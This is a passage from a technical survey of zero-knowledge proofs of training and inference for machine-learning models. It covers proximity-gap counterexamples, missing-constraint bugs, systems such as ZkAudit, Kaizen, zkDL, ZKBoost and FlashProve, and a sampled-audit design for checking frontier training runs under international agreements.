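Many designers assumed the conjecture because it halves the number of entries. Within about a week in November 2025, three groups published papers that refuted versions of it. *On Proximity Gaps for Reed–Solomon Codes* (Ben-Sasson, Carmon and colleagues, 2025) shows that no fixed power of n limits the number of exceptional values of z for all Reed–Solomon codes up to capacity. One example uses a code with minimum distance 15/16 and tables f and g for which f + z · g is within ¾ of the code for nearly every z, yet no two tables in the code match f and g together in more than ⅛ of the places.

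Their examples use fields of characteristic 2, in which 1 + 1 = 0, and they suggested that the conjecture might still hold for prime fields. Krachun, Kazanin and Haböck (2026) later found a counterexample for prime fields in *Failure of proximity gaps close to capacity*. It applies only close to capacity, at a margin proportional to 1/log n, so much of the range above the Johnson radius remains open.

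Crites and Stewart (2025), in *On Reed–Solomon Proximity Gaps Conjectures*, refute three conjectures that SNARK designers had used and propose weaker ones. A quick proof of the weaker conjectures is unlikely, because Crites and Stewart also show that proving them with a small enough error would yield new results on list decoding, the old problem of how many tables in a code can lie near an arbitrary table.

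The refutations lower the security that designers can claim, though they do not give an attacker a ready way to forge files. Kadianakis (2025), in *Shipping an L1 zkEVM #2*, writes that a system advertised at 100 bits might have only 80, which would reduce the computation needed for a forgery by a factor of a million. Designers can restore the margin by having the verifier read more entries. zkSecurity's *Proximity Gaps* estimates that moving to proven parameters roughly doubles the length of the file and the verifier's time, as the table suggests, and leaves the prover's time mostly unchanged. For designers who rely on what is left of the conjecture, the increase is only 2–3%.

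Ben-Sasson and colleagues also reduced the proven upper bound on the number of exceptional values of z below the Johnson radius, from the order of n² to the order of n. For the sizes they give as typical, n = 2²⁰ and a field of 2¹²⁰ elements, this lowers the bound on the chance of drawing an exceptional z from 2⁻⁸⁰ to 2⁻¹⁰⁰. These figures ignore constant factors, which grow near the Johnson radius.

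Another repair is to change the code. *Optimal Proximity Gaps for Subspace-Design Codes and (Random) Reed-Solomon Codes* (Goyal and Guruswami, 2025) proves the best possible gaps for Reed-Solomon codes with randomly chosen evaluation points. *Optimal Proximity Gap for Folded Reed–Solomon Codes via Subspace Designs* (2026) proves gaps up to capacity for folded codes, which bundle several values into each entry. Existing systems mostly use ordinary Reed-Solomon codes with highly regular evaluation points, which make the prover's computations fast, so they cannot adopt either result just by changing a parameter.

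Kadianakis gave the teams that build Ethereum provers until the end of May 2026 to reach 100 bits of provable security and until the end of the year to reach 128 bits. In February, *zkEVM Security Sprint* (Khovratovich, Zapico and Kadianakis, 2026) restated these deadlines and set out detailed requirements for documenting each system's architecture. In August, the Ethereum Foundation's *Raising machine-checked security benchmarks to advance hash-based SNARKs through agentic collaboration* (2026) still said that the 128-bit guarantee of deployed systems holds in full only if the conjectures are true. It announced a public challenge to raise the proven bound for one Reed-Solomon problem to 128 bits, with software checking every submitted proof.

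### Missing constraints and other coding errors

If a programmer leaves out a constraint, even a sound SNARK proves a weaker statement than the auditor intended. Replacing the argument with a proof in the strict sense would not help, because the weaker statement is true.

Suppose a circuit stores the toy run's numbers as whole hundredths. In the second step, the derivative is −5.2, so the weight must increase by 520 hundredths times the learning rate, 0.1. The circuit therefore has to divide 520 by 10. A finite field has no division with remainder, so the trainer supplies a quotient q and a remainder r, and the constraints require that 520 = 10q + r and that r is between 0 and 9. The correct values are q = 52 and r = 0, which take the weight from 0.20 to 0.72. Without the range check on r, the trainer could use q = 70 and r = −180, which also satisfy the equation but take the weight to 0.90.

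Xue and colleagues found range checks of this type throughout the circuits that two frameworks, ezkl and zkml, generate for running trained neural networks. They note that attackers have used missing constraints in deployed systems to forge transactions. Developers still have a reason to remove checks, because proving time grows with the number of constraints and many checks are redundant. Xue and colleagues built a tool that removes 25.5% of constraints on average and cuts proving time by a third.

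Removing checks by hand is risky because two checks can each be redundant only while the other is present. If x + y = 10, and x and y must both lie between 0 and 10, each range check follows from the equation and the other check. If both checks were removed, x = 500 and y = −490 would pass. The tool therefore deletes a check only if it can derive the same restriction from the constraints that remain.

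Programmers also make mistakes in the Fiat-Shamir step, usually by failing to make a challenge depend on everything that came before it. In October 2023 the maintainers of gnark, a library for building SNARKs, issued a critical security advisory for an error of this kind. NVD's *CVE-2026-46654* (2026) records another in Plonky3, a toolkit for hash-based systems. An attacker could construct different message sequences that produced identical challenges before the developers fixed the error.

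An auditor who learns years later that the circuit lacked a constraint cannot tell from the stored proof whether the trainer exploited the gap. The proof hides the witness, so a proof of an honest run looks the same as a forged one. To settle the question, the trainer would have to prove the claim again with the corrected circuit, which it can do only if it kept the record of the run.

### When the prover is a state

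If states agree to limit the training of large models, the party that makes the file may be a government with far more computing power than a company would use for a forgery. The Bitcoin network computes roughly 10²¹ hashes per second. At that rate, with one hash per attempt, 2¹²⁸ attempts would take about 10 billion years and 2¹⁰⁰ would take 40 years, but 2⁸⁰ would take only 20 minutes. A single machine making a billion attempts per second would need 38 million years for 2⁸⁰. Bitcoin hardware can compute only one type of hash function, but a state could order chips for others. The loss of 20 bits that Kadianakis describes could therefore determine whether a state can forge a file.

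A state may also be ahead of public research. If it secretly had a large quantum computer, it could extract τ from the public parameters of a pairing-based system, and the other parties would have no sign of it. This favours hash-based systems with proven parameters. If the parties choose a pairing-based system, each should take part in the setup, although this protects them only from leaked shares, not from a quantum computer.

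People have some chance of noticing forged proofs on a blockchain. As Kadianakis points out, someone who can forge a proof for Ethereum can create tokens from nothing or steal funds, and the victims have reason to investigate. When someone forges a proof of training, no money goes missing, and a state that finds a flaw in a treaty's proof system has every reason to keep it secret. The absence of known forgeries would therefore be weak evidence that the system was secure.

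The inspecting states could question the trainer live instead of checking a proof file. The trainer would then get only one attempt, in front of witnesses, so a soundness error of 2⁻⁴⁰ would be enough, and nobody would have to trust the Fiat-Shamir transformation. Several states can share one session if they choose the challenges jointly. Each commits to a random string, then they all open their commitments and XOR the strings, so each state has to trust only its own string. The states would still have to assume that the trainer cannot break its own commitments. They would also have to examine the constraints, because live questioning does not reveal a missing range check.

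## The relations used in published proofs of training, 2023 to 2026

In some published proofs of training, the relation covers every update of the weights, while in others it covers only the finished model. Audits that repeat all or part of the training run do not need such a relation.

### Checking a run by repeating it

In *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*, Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024) reject a full replay of training because the trainer would have to release the data, the random seed and the final weights. They also reject secure multiparty computation, in which several parties compute on data that none of them can see. They estimate that training an eight-layer network this way could take 5 petabytes of communication if participants may cheat.

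In 2021 Hengrui Jia and colleagues proposed proof of learning, a form of replay that requires less computation. The trainer saves its weights at regular intervals, and the auditor repeats only a few intervals, starting from the saved weights. In the toy run, the auditor could start from the logged weight 0.2, train on (2, 3) and compare the result with 0.72. The auditor has to see the data and the saved weights, and accept small differences because hardware varies in how it rounds. Other researchers later used this tolerance to construct false logs that pass the check and take less computation than training.

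Megha Srivastava, Simran Arora and Dan Boneh removed the tolerance in 2024. In their method, the trainer computes at a higher precision than it reports and logs its rounding decisions, so that an auditor with a different GPU can get identical weights. If their results differ, a binary search over the hashes of their checkpoints finds the first step on which they disagree, which takes about 20 comparisons for a million steps. As *zkLLMPoT* points out, this method still needs a third party who can repeat the training. That party also sees the data, and the guarantee depends on its honesty.

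*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes repeating the computation in an air-gapped environment, meaning on computers with no connection to the outside. The parties would check random samples from records the trainer had committed to earlier. They would have to trust the equipment that decides what information may leave. The paper treats zero-knowledge proofs as a second option, for use if they mature.

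In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) move the repetition of training updates to the trainer's own machines. A program running beside the training writes a record of each update, containing hashes of the data batch and the optimiser's state and a fingerprint of the weights before and after. To compute the fingerprint, the program multiplies each weight matrix by a fixed matrix with fewer columns and hashes the result. A change to the weights that leaves this product the same has to alter many weights at once. The program signs the records, links them in a chain, and replays randomly chosen updates to check that they follow the declared rule. Liu and Sharma call the finished chain a witness, although it is a public certificate rather than the private witness of an NP relation.

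If the program replays 1% of the updates, a single false update goes undetected with probability 99%, and 500 false updates all go undetected with probability 0.7%. The method therefore detects large deviations much better than small ones. In a test with a 2-billion-parameter language model, it added at most 19% to the training time and 11% to the memory.

The verifier needs the initial weights and initial optimiser state. If it also has the training data, the certificate protects it against undeclared data and against false claims that the trainer withheld a sample. If it has the final model but not the data, the certificate protects it only against undeclared data. Both guarantees assume that the trainer cannot find hash collisions. The fast implementation also assumes that the trainer cannot copy or alter an obfuscated program running on a machine it controls, which Liu and Sharma call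 an engineering assumption. Their formal proofs instead assume a cryptographically secure link, such as a zkVM, which produces a zero-knowledge argument for the execution of any program.

### The first relation: logistic regression

Garg, Goel and colleagues, in *Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training*, introduced the name "zero-knowledge proof of training" in 2023, together with a definition. Their relation has the following parts:

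- Instance: a commitment to the model, a commitment to the dataset, and the training algorithm with its settings, such as the number of steps, the learning rate and the batch size.
- Witness: the model, the dataset and the random strings behind the commitments.
- Conditions: the commitments open to the model and the dataset, and the algorithm produces the model from the dataset.

One published system proves the training of a logistic regression model, which predicts a yes or no from a weighted sum of the inputs. Existing tools had difficulty even with a model this small. An earlier attempt with a linear model ran out of memory on a dataset of 2,000 points, because most SNARK provers must keep a record of the whole computation in memory. MPC in the head, the technique with imaginary parties, avoids this problem, but its proofs are as long as the computation.

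The system uses SNARK techniques for additions and multiplications, and MPC in the head for the rounding in between. Suppose it stores numbers as whole hundredths. Multiplying 0.72 by 0.20 gives 72 × 20 = 1,440, and the system must remove the last two digits to get back to hundredths. The number is secret, so the imaginary parties add a random mask, say 5,317, and reveal only the sum, 6,757. They also hold the mask's last two digits, 17, in secret form. Subtracting 17 from 57 gives 40, the part of 1,440 to remove. The result is 14, obtained without revealing the original number.

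The test dataset had 262,144 records with 1,024 features each, about 4 gigabytes. The prover spent 3,690 seconds on the data checks and 518 seconds on the training itself. The verifier needed 26.5 seconds, and the proof was less than 350 megabytes. Ordinary training on these data takes about 1 second, so proving took about 4,200 times as long, not counting a preparatory phase that Garg and colleagues did not time. Part of the slowdown comes from the 128-bit finite field that the protocol requires, in which training takes 11.5 seconds. The data checks do not depend on the model, so a trainer can reuse them for another model trained on the same dataset.

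### zkDL: one proof for all layers and steps

A neural network adds two difficulties. Its activation functions are not polynomials, and its layers and training steps have to run in order, which makes the circuit very deep. Sun, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *zkDL*, use the same device against both. Their relation is as follows:

- Instance: the network's structure, the training rule and number of steps, and commitments to the hidden data and values.
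- Witness: the data, the weights after every step, and the values and derivatives that enter and leave every activation function, with their signs and absolute values.
- Conditions: every matrix product, activation and weight update is correct.

The activation function is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Let z be its input, a its output, z′ the absolute value of z, and s a bit that is 1 when z is positive. In the backward pass, ReLU either passes on a derivative g or replaces it with zero. Calling the result h, the conditions are

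z = z′ · (2s − 1), a = z′ · s, h = g · s.

For z = −3, the trainer supplies z′ = 3 and s = 0, so a and h are both zero. These equations are polynomial, and a sum-check can test them all together. The relation must also require s to be 0 or 1 and z′ to be non-negative. Otherwise a trainer could use z′ = −3 and s = 1, which satisfy the equations and let −3 pass through ReLU unchanged.

Since the trainer commits to the values on both sides of every ReLU, the verifier need not work back through the layers one at a time. All matrix products of the same shape, from every layer and every step, can go side by side into one wide, shallow circuit. This removes the long chain of rounds that made GKR impractical for a training run. In exchange, the trainer must commit to the intermediate values of the entire run. Separate commitments to N tables of equal size would be about √N times as long as one joint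 commitment, because the length of a commitment grows with the square root of the amount of data. Because the commitments are short, zkDL is an argument rather than a proof.

For an eight-layer network with 10 million parameters and batches of 64 images, the prover took less than a second per update on a GPU. Updating such a network takes at least 4 billion arithmetic operations, which a modern GPU can in principle do in under a millisecond. Liu and Sharma consider such methods usually too slow to be practical. Sun and colleagues assume that the verifier follows the protocol and only tries to learn secrets from what it receives. This form of zero knowledge is weaker than the original one, which also covers verifiers that cheat.

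### ZkAudit: commit first, answer questions later

A regulator may not know at the time of training what it will want to ask. ZkAudit, the system of Waiwitlikhit and colleagues, therefore uses two relations that share the same commitments. The relation for training is:

- Instance: the network's architecture, the start weights if they are public, a commitment to each data point, a public random string, and a commitment to the final weights.
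- Witness: the data, the weights after every update, the intermediate values and the random strings behind the commitments.
- Conditions: the trainer used the data in the order that the public string determines, each update follows from the previous weights and the batch, and the last weights match the final commitment.

The trainer must commit to the data before it obtains the public string, so it cannot choose an order that steers the model.

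Later, an auditor sends a function F, such as a search for copyrighted images, and the trainer proves a statement in the relation for audits:

- Instance: the earlier commitments to the data and final weights, the function F and an answer y.
- Witness: the data, the weights and the random strings.
- Condition: F applied to the data and weights gives y.

The trainer generates the proof of training once and can then answer any number of questions about the same data and model. The architecture stays public. The system does not detect poisoned data, which an attacker has altered to give the model a hidden flaw.

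Waiwitlikhit and colleagues describe these guarantees as unconditional, but their analysis assumes that the hash function resists collisions and that the SNARKs are secure. For D data points and T steps, the system uses at most D + 4T hashes, commitments and SNARKs, and they conclude that each needs D + 4T times as many bits of security as the whole system. However, log₂(D + 4T) extra bits are enough, because the overall chance of failure is at most the sum of the individual chances. For a million data points and a million steps, that is 23 extra bits.

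Proving one training update of the image-classification network MobileNet v2 on a single image took between 47.5 and 328.3 seconds, depending on the precision. At these rates, proving one pass over 10,000 images would take between 5.5 and 38 days on one machine. Verifying each proof takes about 10 milliseconds. At cloud prices, the cheapest full audits cost $10 for a small recommender system and $108 for an image classifier.

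### Kaizen: each argument checks the previous one

If the trainer publishes a separate argument for each step, the auditor's work grows with the length of the run. At 10 milliseconds each, a million arguments would take nearly three hours to check, and the auditor would have to store them all. Kaizen, which Kasra Abbaszadeh, Christodoulos Pappas, Jonathan Katz and Dimitrios Papadopoulos published in 2024, gives the auditor a single argument to check, however many steps the run has. It uses recursion, following Valiant's idea of incrementally verifiable computation. The argument for each step also proves that the prover holds a valid argument for all the earlier steps.

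In outline, the relation for step t is:

- Instance: commitments to the dataset, the start weights and the weights after step t, along with the training rule and the number t.
- Witness: the weights before and after the step, the data batch, the random strings, the commitment to the weights after step t − 1, and the argument for step t − 1.
- Conditions: the commitments open correctly, the rule takes the old weights to the new ones, and the verifier's program accepts the earlier argument for the earlier commitment.

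In the toy run, the trainer first proves that the rule changes the weight from 0 to 0.2 on the first data point. The trainer then proves two things together: that the rule changes the weight from 0.2 to 0.72 on the second data point, and that the trainer has an argument for the first step that the verifier would accept. The auditor checks only this second argument, so the trainer can discard the first. At step 1 there is no earlier argument, so the relation checks the start weights instead. The trainer does not have to decide in advance how many steps to take.

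The last condition places the verifier's program inside the statement, so the trainer has to prove every operation of that program at every step. Recursion is therefore practical only if verification takes very little computation. Kaizen proves each step with a GKR-style protocol and merges polynomial commitment openings from different steps, which would otherwise take the most computation to verify.

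Recursion also weakens the security argument. Because arguments that the verifier accepts can exist for false claims, soundness depends on extracting the earlier argument from the prover. The extractor recovers the argument for step t − 1, treats the program that produced it as a new prover, and repeats the process. If each extraction takes twice as long as running its prover, 40 levels multiply the time by about a trillion. A chain of a million steps is therefore far too long for the usual proof, and designers generally assume that long chains are secure. They can also combine the arguments in pairs, as in a Merkle tree, which reduces a million steps to 20 levels.

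The verifier of a Fiat-Shamir argument computes hashes, so a recursive statement has to include the hash function's code. A random oracle has no code, so the usual security proof in the random-oracle model does not apply to such a statement. A designer also cannot normally defend against the 2025 attack on GKR by choosing a hash function too deep for the circuit to evaluate, because the recursive circuit has to evaluate that function.

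Kaizen takes about 15 minutes to prove one iteration on VGG-11, an image-classification network, with 10 million parameters and batches of 16. Proving a run of 100,000 iterations would take almost three years at that rate. The final argument is 1.63 megabytes and takes 130 milliseconds to verify, whatever the number of iterations. Each step of the recursion uses the previous step's argument, so the trainer cannot divide the steps among many machines unless it arranges the recursion as a tree.

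A prover can also use recursion to split up a single computation. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) cuts the large matrices of a language model into rows and fixed-size segments, proves each piece, and merges the results into one argument of constant length. The method is intended for models as large as DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters.

### ZKBoost: checking a result without repeating the work

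The relation in ZKBoost, the XGBoost system of Melissaris and colleagues, has the same instance and witness as the relation for logistic regression, except that the training algorithm is fixed. The main advance is that the relation checks the last condition by examining the finished decision trees, without growing them again. In the same way, one can verify that a list is in order by comparing neighbouring entries, without sorting it again.

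XGBoost grows each tree from the top. It divides the data at one node after another, always choosing the split with the greatest gain, which measures how much the split improves the predictions. Proving this directly is expensive, because the trainer has to move hidden data points between hidden groups. Each tree also corrects the errors of the earlier trees, so the trainer would have to prove them in order. ZKBoost starts with the finished trees, which are already in the witness, and proceeds as follows:

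1. It sends every data point through every tree and records the leaf it reaches and the updated prediction.
2. It uses these leaves to add up the derivatives of the loss at each node, from the bottom of the tree upwards.
3. It checks that no other split at a node would have had a greater gain, and that the value at each leaf follows from the totals.

The trainer can prove steps 2 and 3 for all trees in parallel, because step 1 already provides the predictions each tree depends on. Melissaris and colleagues prove that the procedure accepts exactly when the training algorithm would have produced the same trees. They also fill removed branches with dummy values, so the verifier doesn't learn the shape of the trees.

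No earlier system covered XGBoost, so the paper on proving XGBoost training adapts its system to random forests, a simpler tree-based method, for comparison. The adapted system was three to six times as fast as Sparrow, the closest earlier system. The prover and verifier run the protocol interactively.

The published measurements concern different tasks and different units of work, so they do not rank the systems:

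| System | What the prover proved | Proving time | Size and verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, 2023 | Complete training on 262,144 records | 70 minutes, plus preparation | under 350 MB, 26.5 seconds |
| zkDL, 2023 | One update, 10 million parameters, 64 images | under 1 second | commitments grow with the square root of the data |
| ZkAudit, 2024 | One update on one image, MobileNet v2 | 47.5 to 328.3 seconds | 10 milliseconds per proof |
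| Kaizen, 2024 | One iteration, VGG-11, 16 images | 15 minutes | 1.63 MB and 130 milliseconds for the whole run |

### What fixed-point arithmetic changes in the claim

All of these systems work in a finite field or a similar system of whole numbers, so each relation has to define training in whole numbers. The relations use fixed-point arithmetic, in which every number is a whole multiple of a small unit. The choice of unit is part of the statement. The toy run ends at 0.72 if the unit is a hundredth. If the unit is a tenth, the second update of 0.52 becomes 0.5 and the run ends at 0.7, so a claim that the final weight is 0.72 is false, although it is correct for the original rule.

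The rule for rounding matters too. Suppose that an update should be 0.07 and the unit is 0.1. Rounding down gives 0, and if the same update occurs ten times, the weight never moves. Rounding to the nearest unit gives 0.1. To divide a by c in this way, ZkAudit uses the condition

2a + c = 2c · b + r, with r at least 0 and below 2c.

For a = 7 and c = 10, the left side is 24, so b = 1 and r = 4. Using this condition instead of ordinary whole-number division improved accuracy by up to 11%.

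More precise units increase proving time because they need longer lookup tables. In ZkAudit's tests, each extra binary digit nearly doubled the proving time. Some functions, such as softmax, also need special treatment. Softmax turns a network's outputs into probabilities by dividing each of several numbers by their sum. In an example from Waiwitlikhit and colleagues that uses units of a thousandth, the correct probabilities are ⅓ and ⅔, but one simple implementation gives ¼ and ½. Scaling the numbers up again before the division fixes the problem.

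A dishonest trainer can also exploit overflow. Modulo 101, 108 equals 7, so a trainer could present a total of 108 as 7 and make a bad split look like the best one. ZKBoost therefore range-checks the values throughout the training record. Faster proof systems often use smaller fields, in which values overflow sooner. According to *Sable* (2026), which describes a system for language-model inference, a sum of 2¹⁵ products of 8-bit numbers can reach 2²⁹ in a field of about 2³¹ elements.

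An accepted argument therefore shows that a particular fixed-point program produces the committed weights from the committed data. A company that trained its model in floating point cannot use such a relation to prove how it obtained that model. It would have to train again in fixed point and deploy the new weights. The 1% accuracy difference reported for ZKBoost suggests that the loss of accuracy is acceptable for XGBoost, and ZkAudit reports little or no loss of accuracy on its small networks, but neither result shows whether the same holds for large language models. ZKBoost's version of XGBoost also omits some features of the production library, including its special handling of missing values.

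### Adding conditions for fairness, privacy and excluded data

A fairness condition compares the model's performance on two groups. Suppose the two data points of the toy run belong to different groups. The final weight has a loss of 0.8192 on the first and 1.2168 on the second, a gap of 0.3976. The instance is true if the public limit on the gap is 0.5, but has no witness if the limit is 0.3. The condition uses only the finished weight, so it adds the same amount of computation to the proof however long the training took.

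The trainer can show that a work is absent from the training data by proving that no committed data point has the same hash as the work. Searching the whole dataset takes a lot of computation, but if the trainer has also committed to a sorted list of the hashes, it only has to prove that two neighbouring entries lie on either side of the missing value, such as 4,790 and 4,835 for a work with hash 4,812. The relation must also include a one-time check that the list is complete and in order.

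This excludes only exact copies, since changing one character gives a different hash. It also covers only the data in the proved run. ZkAudit lets a trainer start from a public pre-trained model, and the excluded work may have been in that model's training data. An auditor concerned with copyright would also need a proof of the earlier training.

Privacy conditions apply to the training procedure. Differentially private training limits how much any one person's data can affect the model. At each step, the trainer caps the derivative from each example and adds random noise. With a cap of 3, the toy run's second derivative of −5.2 would become −3 before the noise is added. The relation therefore needs conditions on both the cap and the noise. A trainer who could choose the noise freely could set it to zero, and an auditor who knew the noise could subtract it. One solution is for the trainer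 to commit to a secret random string before the auditor sends a public one. The relation then requires the noise to be derived from both strings. *zkLLMPoT* reports that existing proofs of differentially private training take on the order of 100 hours even for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images.

Tests of the finished weights cannot establish that a model was trained with differential privacy, because training with and without noise can produce the same weights by chance. They also cannot establish that particular data was excluded, because different datasets can produce the same model. Proving either claim requires a relation that covers the training process.

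### Proving a score instead of a training run

The relation in *zkLLMPoT* covers only the score of a committed language model, so it includes neither the training data nor the optimiser. The protocol fixes the order of events:

1. The auditor chooses the measure, such as the loss on the next word, and a range of acceptable scores.
2. The trainer fixes the circuit and commits to the weights.
3. The auditor chooses the test sequences and sends them.
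4. The trainer computes the score and proves that the committed weights produce it.

If the trainer saw the test first, it could fit the weights to the answers. In the toy example, the weight 1.6 has a total loss of 0.10 on the points (1, 2) and (2, 3), compared with 2.036 for the weight the training run produced.

Proving took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion. Verification took less than half a second with sequences of 512 tokens. These times are for the network's main operations, measured separately, rather than for a complete audit. They do not grow with the length of the training run, whereas Kaizen's proving time increases by 15 minutes with every iteration.

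Despite its title, the paper does not offer a proof of training, and it states that the protocol does not bind the backward pass. Weights that were stolen, trained on forbidden data or produced by a run ten times the permitted size would all satisfy the relation if they reached the score. An auditor can therefore use the protocol to establish that a model is capable or that it refuses certain requests on a test set, but not to enforce a limit on training computation. The paper also suggests using the loss on a single text as a sign that the model memorised it. A very low loss is evidence that the text was in the training data, but a high loss doesn't show that it was absent.

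### FlashProve: inference at 400 billion parameters

The largest model with detailed published measurements of this kind belongs to a system for inference, meaning the use of a trained model to produce answers. In November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, an open-source research prototype. The page of Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* introduces it in a post called "Progress on provable inference for large language models". The provider commits to a model's weights and then proves that a particular reply came from them:

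- Instance: the commitment to the weights, the public architecture, the prompt and the reply.
- Witness: the weights and the intermediate values.
- Condition: the model, computed in whole-number arithmetic, gives each checked token of the reply the highest score among all possible next tokens.

The test model was Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters but uses about 17 billion of them for each token. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* reports that one H100 GPU, with 24 processor cores, proved about 110 tokens per second. A request of 1,024 tokens therefore takes about 9 seconds to prove. The proof is 18.78 megabytes. Checking it takes longer than producing it, at 17 seconds on 24 processor threads or 21 seconds on one, but the client needs neither a GPU nor the weights.

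Proving with FlashProve took about 72 times as much GPU time as ordinary processing of the same text, and 94 times at the heaviest load. An earlier system, VerInf, needed 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens with the same model, according to figures from Anthropic's technical report, reported in Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026). FlashProve's rate is more than 5,000 times as high, although the two systems may not have used equal hardware. The main benchmark checked only one generated token per request, as Ticong notes in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*, but checking every token of the reply did not measurably change the speed.

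FlashProve's relation handles at most 1,024 tokens and one type of architecture, and it requires the model to generate text without random sampling. It also uses integer arithmetic, whereas models ordinarily run in floating point. Of 192 replies that the model had produced in floating point, none matched the integer version's top-ranked token at every position. A provider that serves the floating-point version therefore cannot prove its replies with this relation, even if it is honest. *Sable* concludes more generally that the server has to run exactly the function that the proof is about.

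The team also used Lean, a language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check, to prove that the protocol is complete, sound and zero-knowledge. They wrote one verifier in Lean and a faster one in C++ for daily use. Help Net Security reports that the team does not promise that the paper, the Lean version of the protocol and the running code agree. The two verifiers gave the same answer on every test proof, but an error in the C++ program could still make it accept a proof that the Lean verifier would reject. An auditor could run the Lean verifier on important proofs, but would still have to read the Lean theorem to check that it states the intended claim.

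PYMNTS's *Anthropic Develops Tools to Confirm AI Models' Identities* (2026) quotes a passage in which Anthropic suggests that proofs of inference could help to verify compliance with limits on the pace of AI development. Such proofs could show that a company serves only an approved model, but they do not show how the model was trained. FlashProve's performance figures, which are for a model with 4-bit weights, do not apply to training. Inference uses only a forward pass, while a training step also includes a backward pass and an update, and it usually needs greater precision than 4-bit weights provide. The weights also change at every step. FlashProve takes 39 minutes to prepare its commitment to one set of weights, which then serves about 16 million requests. Preparing such a commitment after each of a million training steps would take the same machine 74 years, so a proof of training needs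 a faster way to commit to weights that it will use only once.

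## A relation for a frontier-scale run and the sampled check of it, 2026

A frontier language model has tens of thousands of times as many parameters as the networks that Kaizen and zkDL handle. Researchers who study how states could check each other's AI development therefore saw little use for zero-knowledge proofs of training. Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) called cryptographic methods "nonviable" for checking that large training runs follow rules, because they slow the computation so much. According to Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) put the overhead of such a proof at a factor of about 500,000 and warned that the proof would expose the model's architecture. At that rate, proving a $100 million training run would cost $50 trillion.

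In June 2026 Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues replied that these objections apply to one way of building the proofs, in which the trainer converts the model to whole-number arithmetic and proves every operation. In their design, the trainer uses ordinary floating-point arithmetic, commits to a record of the run as it proceeds, and later proves only the parts that the auditor picks at random. The design covers pre-training of dense models, which use all their weights for every token, at a single site. It does not yet cover mixture-of-experts models or reinforcement learning, both increasingly important at the frontier. Nobody has built the system, and its designers estimate that a proof of concept would take about three years.

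### The execution relation

The design starts from a relation for the complete run. The instance contains:

- a starting commitment, which is a hash of the private training specification, the root of the dataset and the root of the start weights;
- the public settings, including the number of steps T, and the auditor's signature key;
- the data entries that the auditor picked for a test step before training, with a digest of the network traffic that this step caused;
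- for every step t, a commitment Cₜ to the weights, the optimiser's state and selected intermediate values, and a digest hₜ of the traffic between machines;
- the last link of a hash chain over these entries, signed by the auditor.

The digests come from a network tap, a device on the cables between the machines. Each link of the chain is a hash of Cₜ, hₜ, the number t and the previous link, so altering or moving an entry changes every later link.

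The witness is everything behind these values: the specification, the compiled checking program, the dataset, the weights after every step, the batches, the random choices, the intermediate values and the raw traffic. The pair belongs to the relation if seven conditions hold:

- U1, commitments: the starting commitment opens correctly, each Cₜ is the root of the values declared for that step, the chain is intact, and the signature is valid.
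- U2, program: the checking program is the one that a public compiler produces from the committed specification.
- U3, data and randomness: every batch and every random choice follows from the committed dataset and a committed seed by declared rules.
- U4, test step: running one step on the auditor's chosen entries, from the start weights, produces the traffic that the tap recorded.
- U5, every step: for each t from 1 to T, the program takes the previous weights and the batch to the new weights, and produces the traffic behind hₜ.
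- U6, operations: every committed value inside a step follows from its inputs, bit for bit.
- U7, layers: the committed output of each layer is the committed input of the next.

In the toy run, the two update equations are U5, and the commitment openings are part of U1.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues call the resulting object an argument rather than a proof because the protocol relies on computational assumptions about the auditor's signature, the hashes used in the roots and the chain, and the hash-based SNARKs that prove individual steps.

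### Checking a sample of the record

Proving U5 for every step would take too much computation, so the trainer proves a weaker statement, the sampled relation. It keeps U1 to U4 but requires U5 to U7 only at certain steps, layers and entries. The auditor must choose these positions so that the trainer cannot predict them, which depends on the order of events:

1. Before training, the auditor draws a random seed and publishes a commitment to it.
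2. During training, the trainer publishes its commitment for each step, and the tap's digest joins it in the chain.
3. After the last step, the auditor signs the final link, which freezes the record.
4. The auditor opens the seed. A pseudorandom function, whose outputs look random to anyone without its key, expands the seed into a list of positions.
5. The trainer reruns the chosen steps and proves that the committed values at those positions satisfy the conditions.

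A trainer that learned the seed before step 3 could follow the rule at the listed positions and cheat everywhere else. The commitment also restrains the auditor, who might otherwise avoid a particular step as a favour to the trainer. If the trainer fails to open a position, the auditor rejects the run instead of drawing a replacement, since a cheating trainer could otherwise refuse the openings that would expose it.

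For an unsampled step, the public record contains only hashes. U1 and U3 formally apply to every step, but the auditor cannot tell from a hash whether the batch behind it came from the committed dataset. For most of the run, the auditor checks only that the trainer published something and did not change it afterwards.

The trainer also has to be able to reproduce any step on demand. The cost estimate covers storing the weights of the last 100 steps, which takes 81 terabytes. At about one second per step, that is less than two minutes of training. To answer challenges about the whole run, the trainer must either keep every snapshot or save checkpoints and recompute the steps in between. With a checkpoint every 100 steps, a million-step run needs 8.1 petabytes for the weights alone, and answering 1,000 random challenges means recomputing about 50,000 steps, or 5% of the run. Alternatively,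 the auditor could divide the run into windows, use a separate seed for each, and finish checking each window before the trainer deletes the data for it. The published error bound does not cover this variant.

### The error bound, term by term

Let k be the number of sampled steps and α the share of steps that are false. In a false step, let β be the share of layers that are false, and in a false operation, let γ be the share of output entries that are false. The auditor checks ℓ layers in each sampled step, N matrix products in each layer and e entries in each product. The probability that a false run passes is then at most the sum of five terms, plus two small corrections for the pseudorandom function and the signature:

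| Term | How the false run passes |
|---|---|
| T · ε_bind | The trainer opens some commitment in two ways |
| k · [(1 − β)^ℓ + ℓN(1 − γ)^e] | The sample includes a false step, but the checks inside it miss the error |
| (1 − α)^k | The sample includes no false step |
| (1 + k) · ε_proof | The trainer forges one of the SNARKs |
| ε_predict + ε_reopen | The trainer predicts the seed, or the auditor opens a different one |

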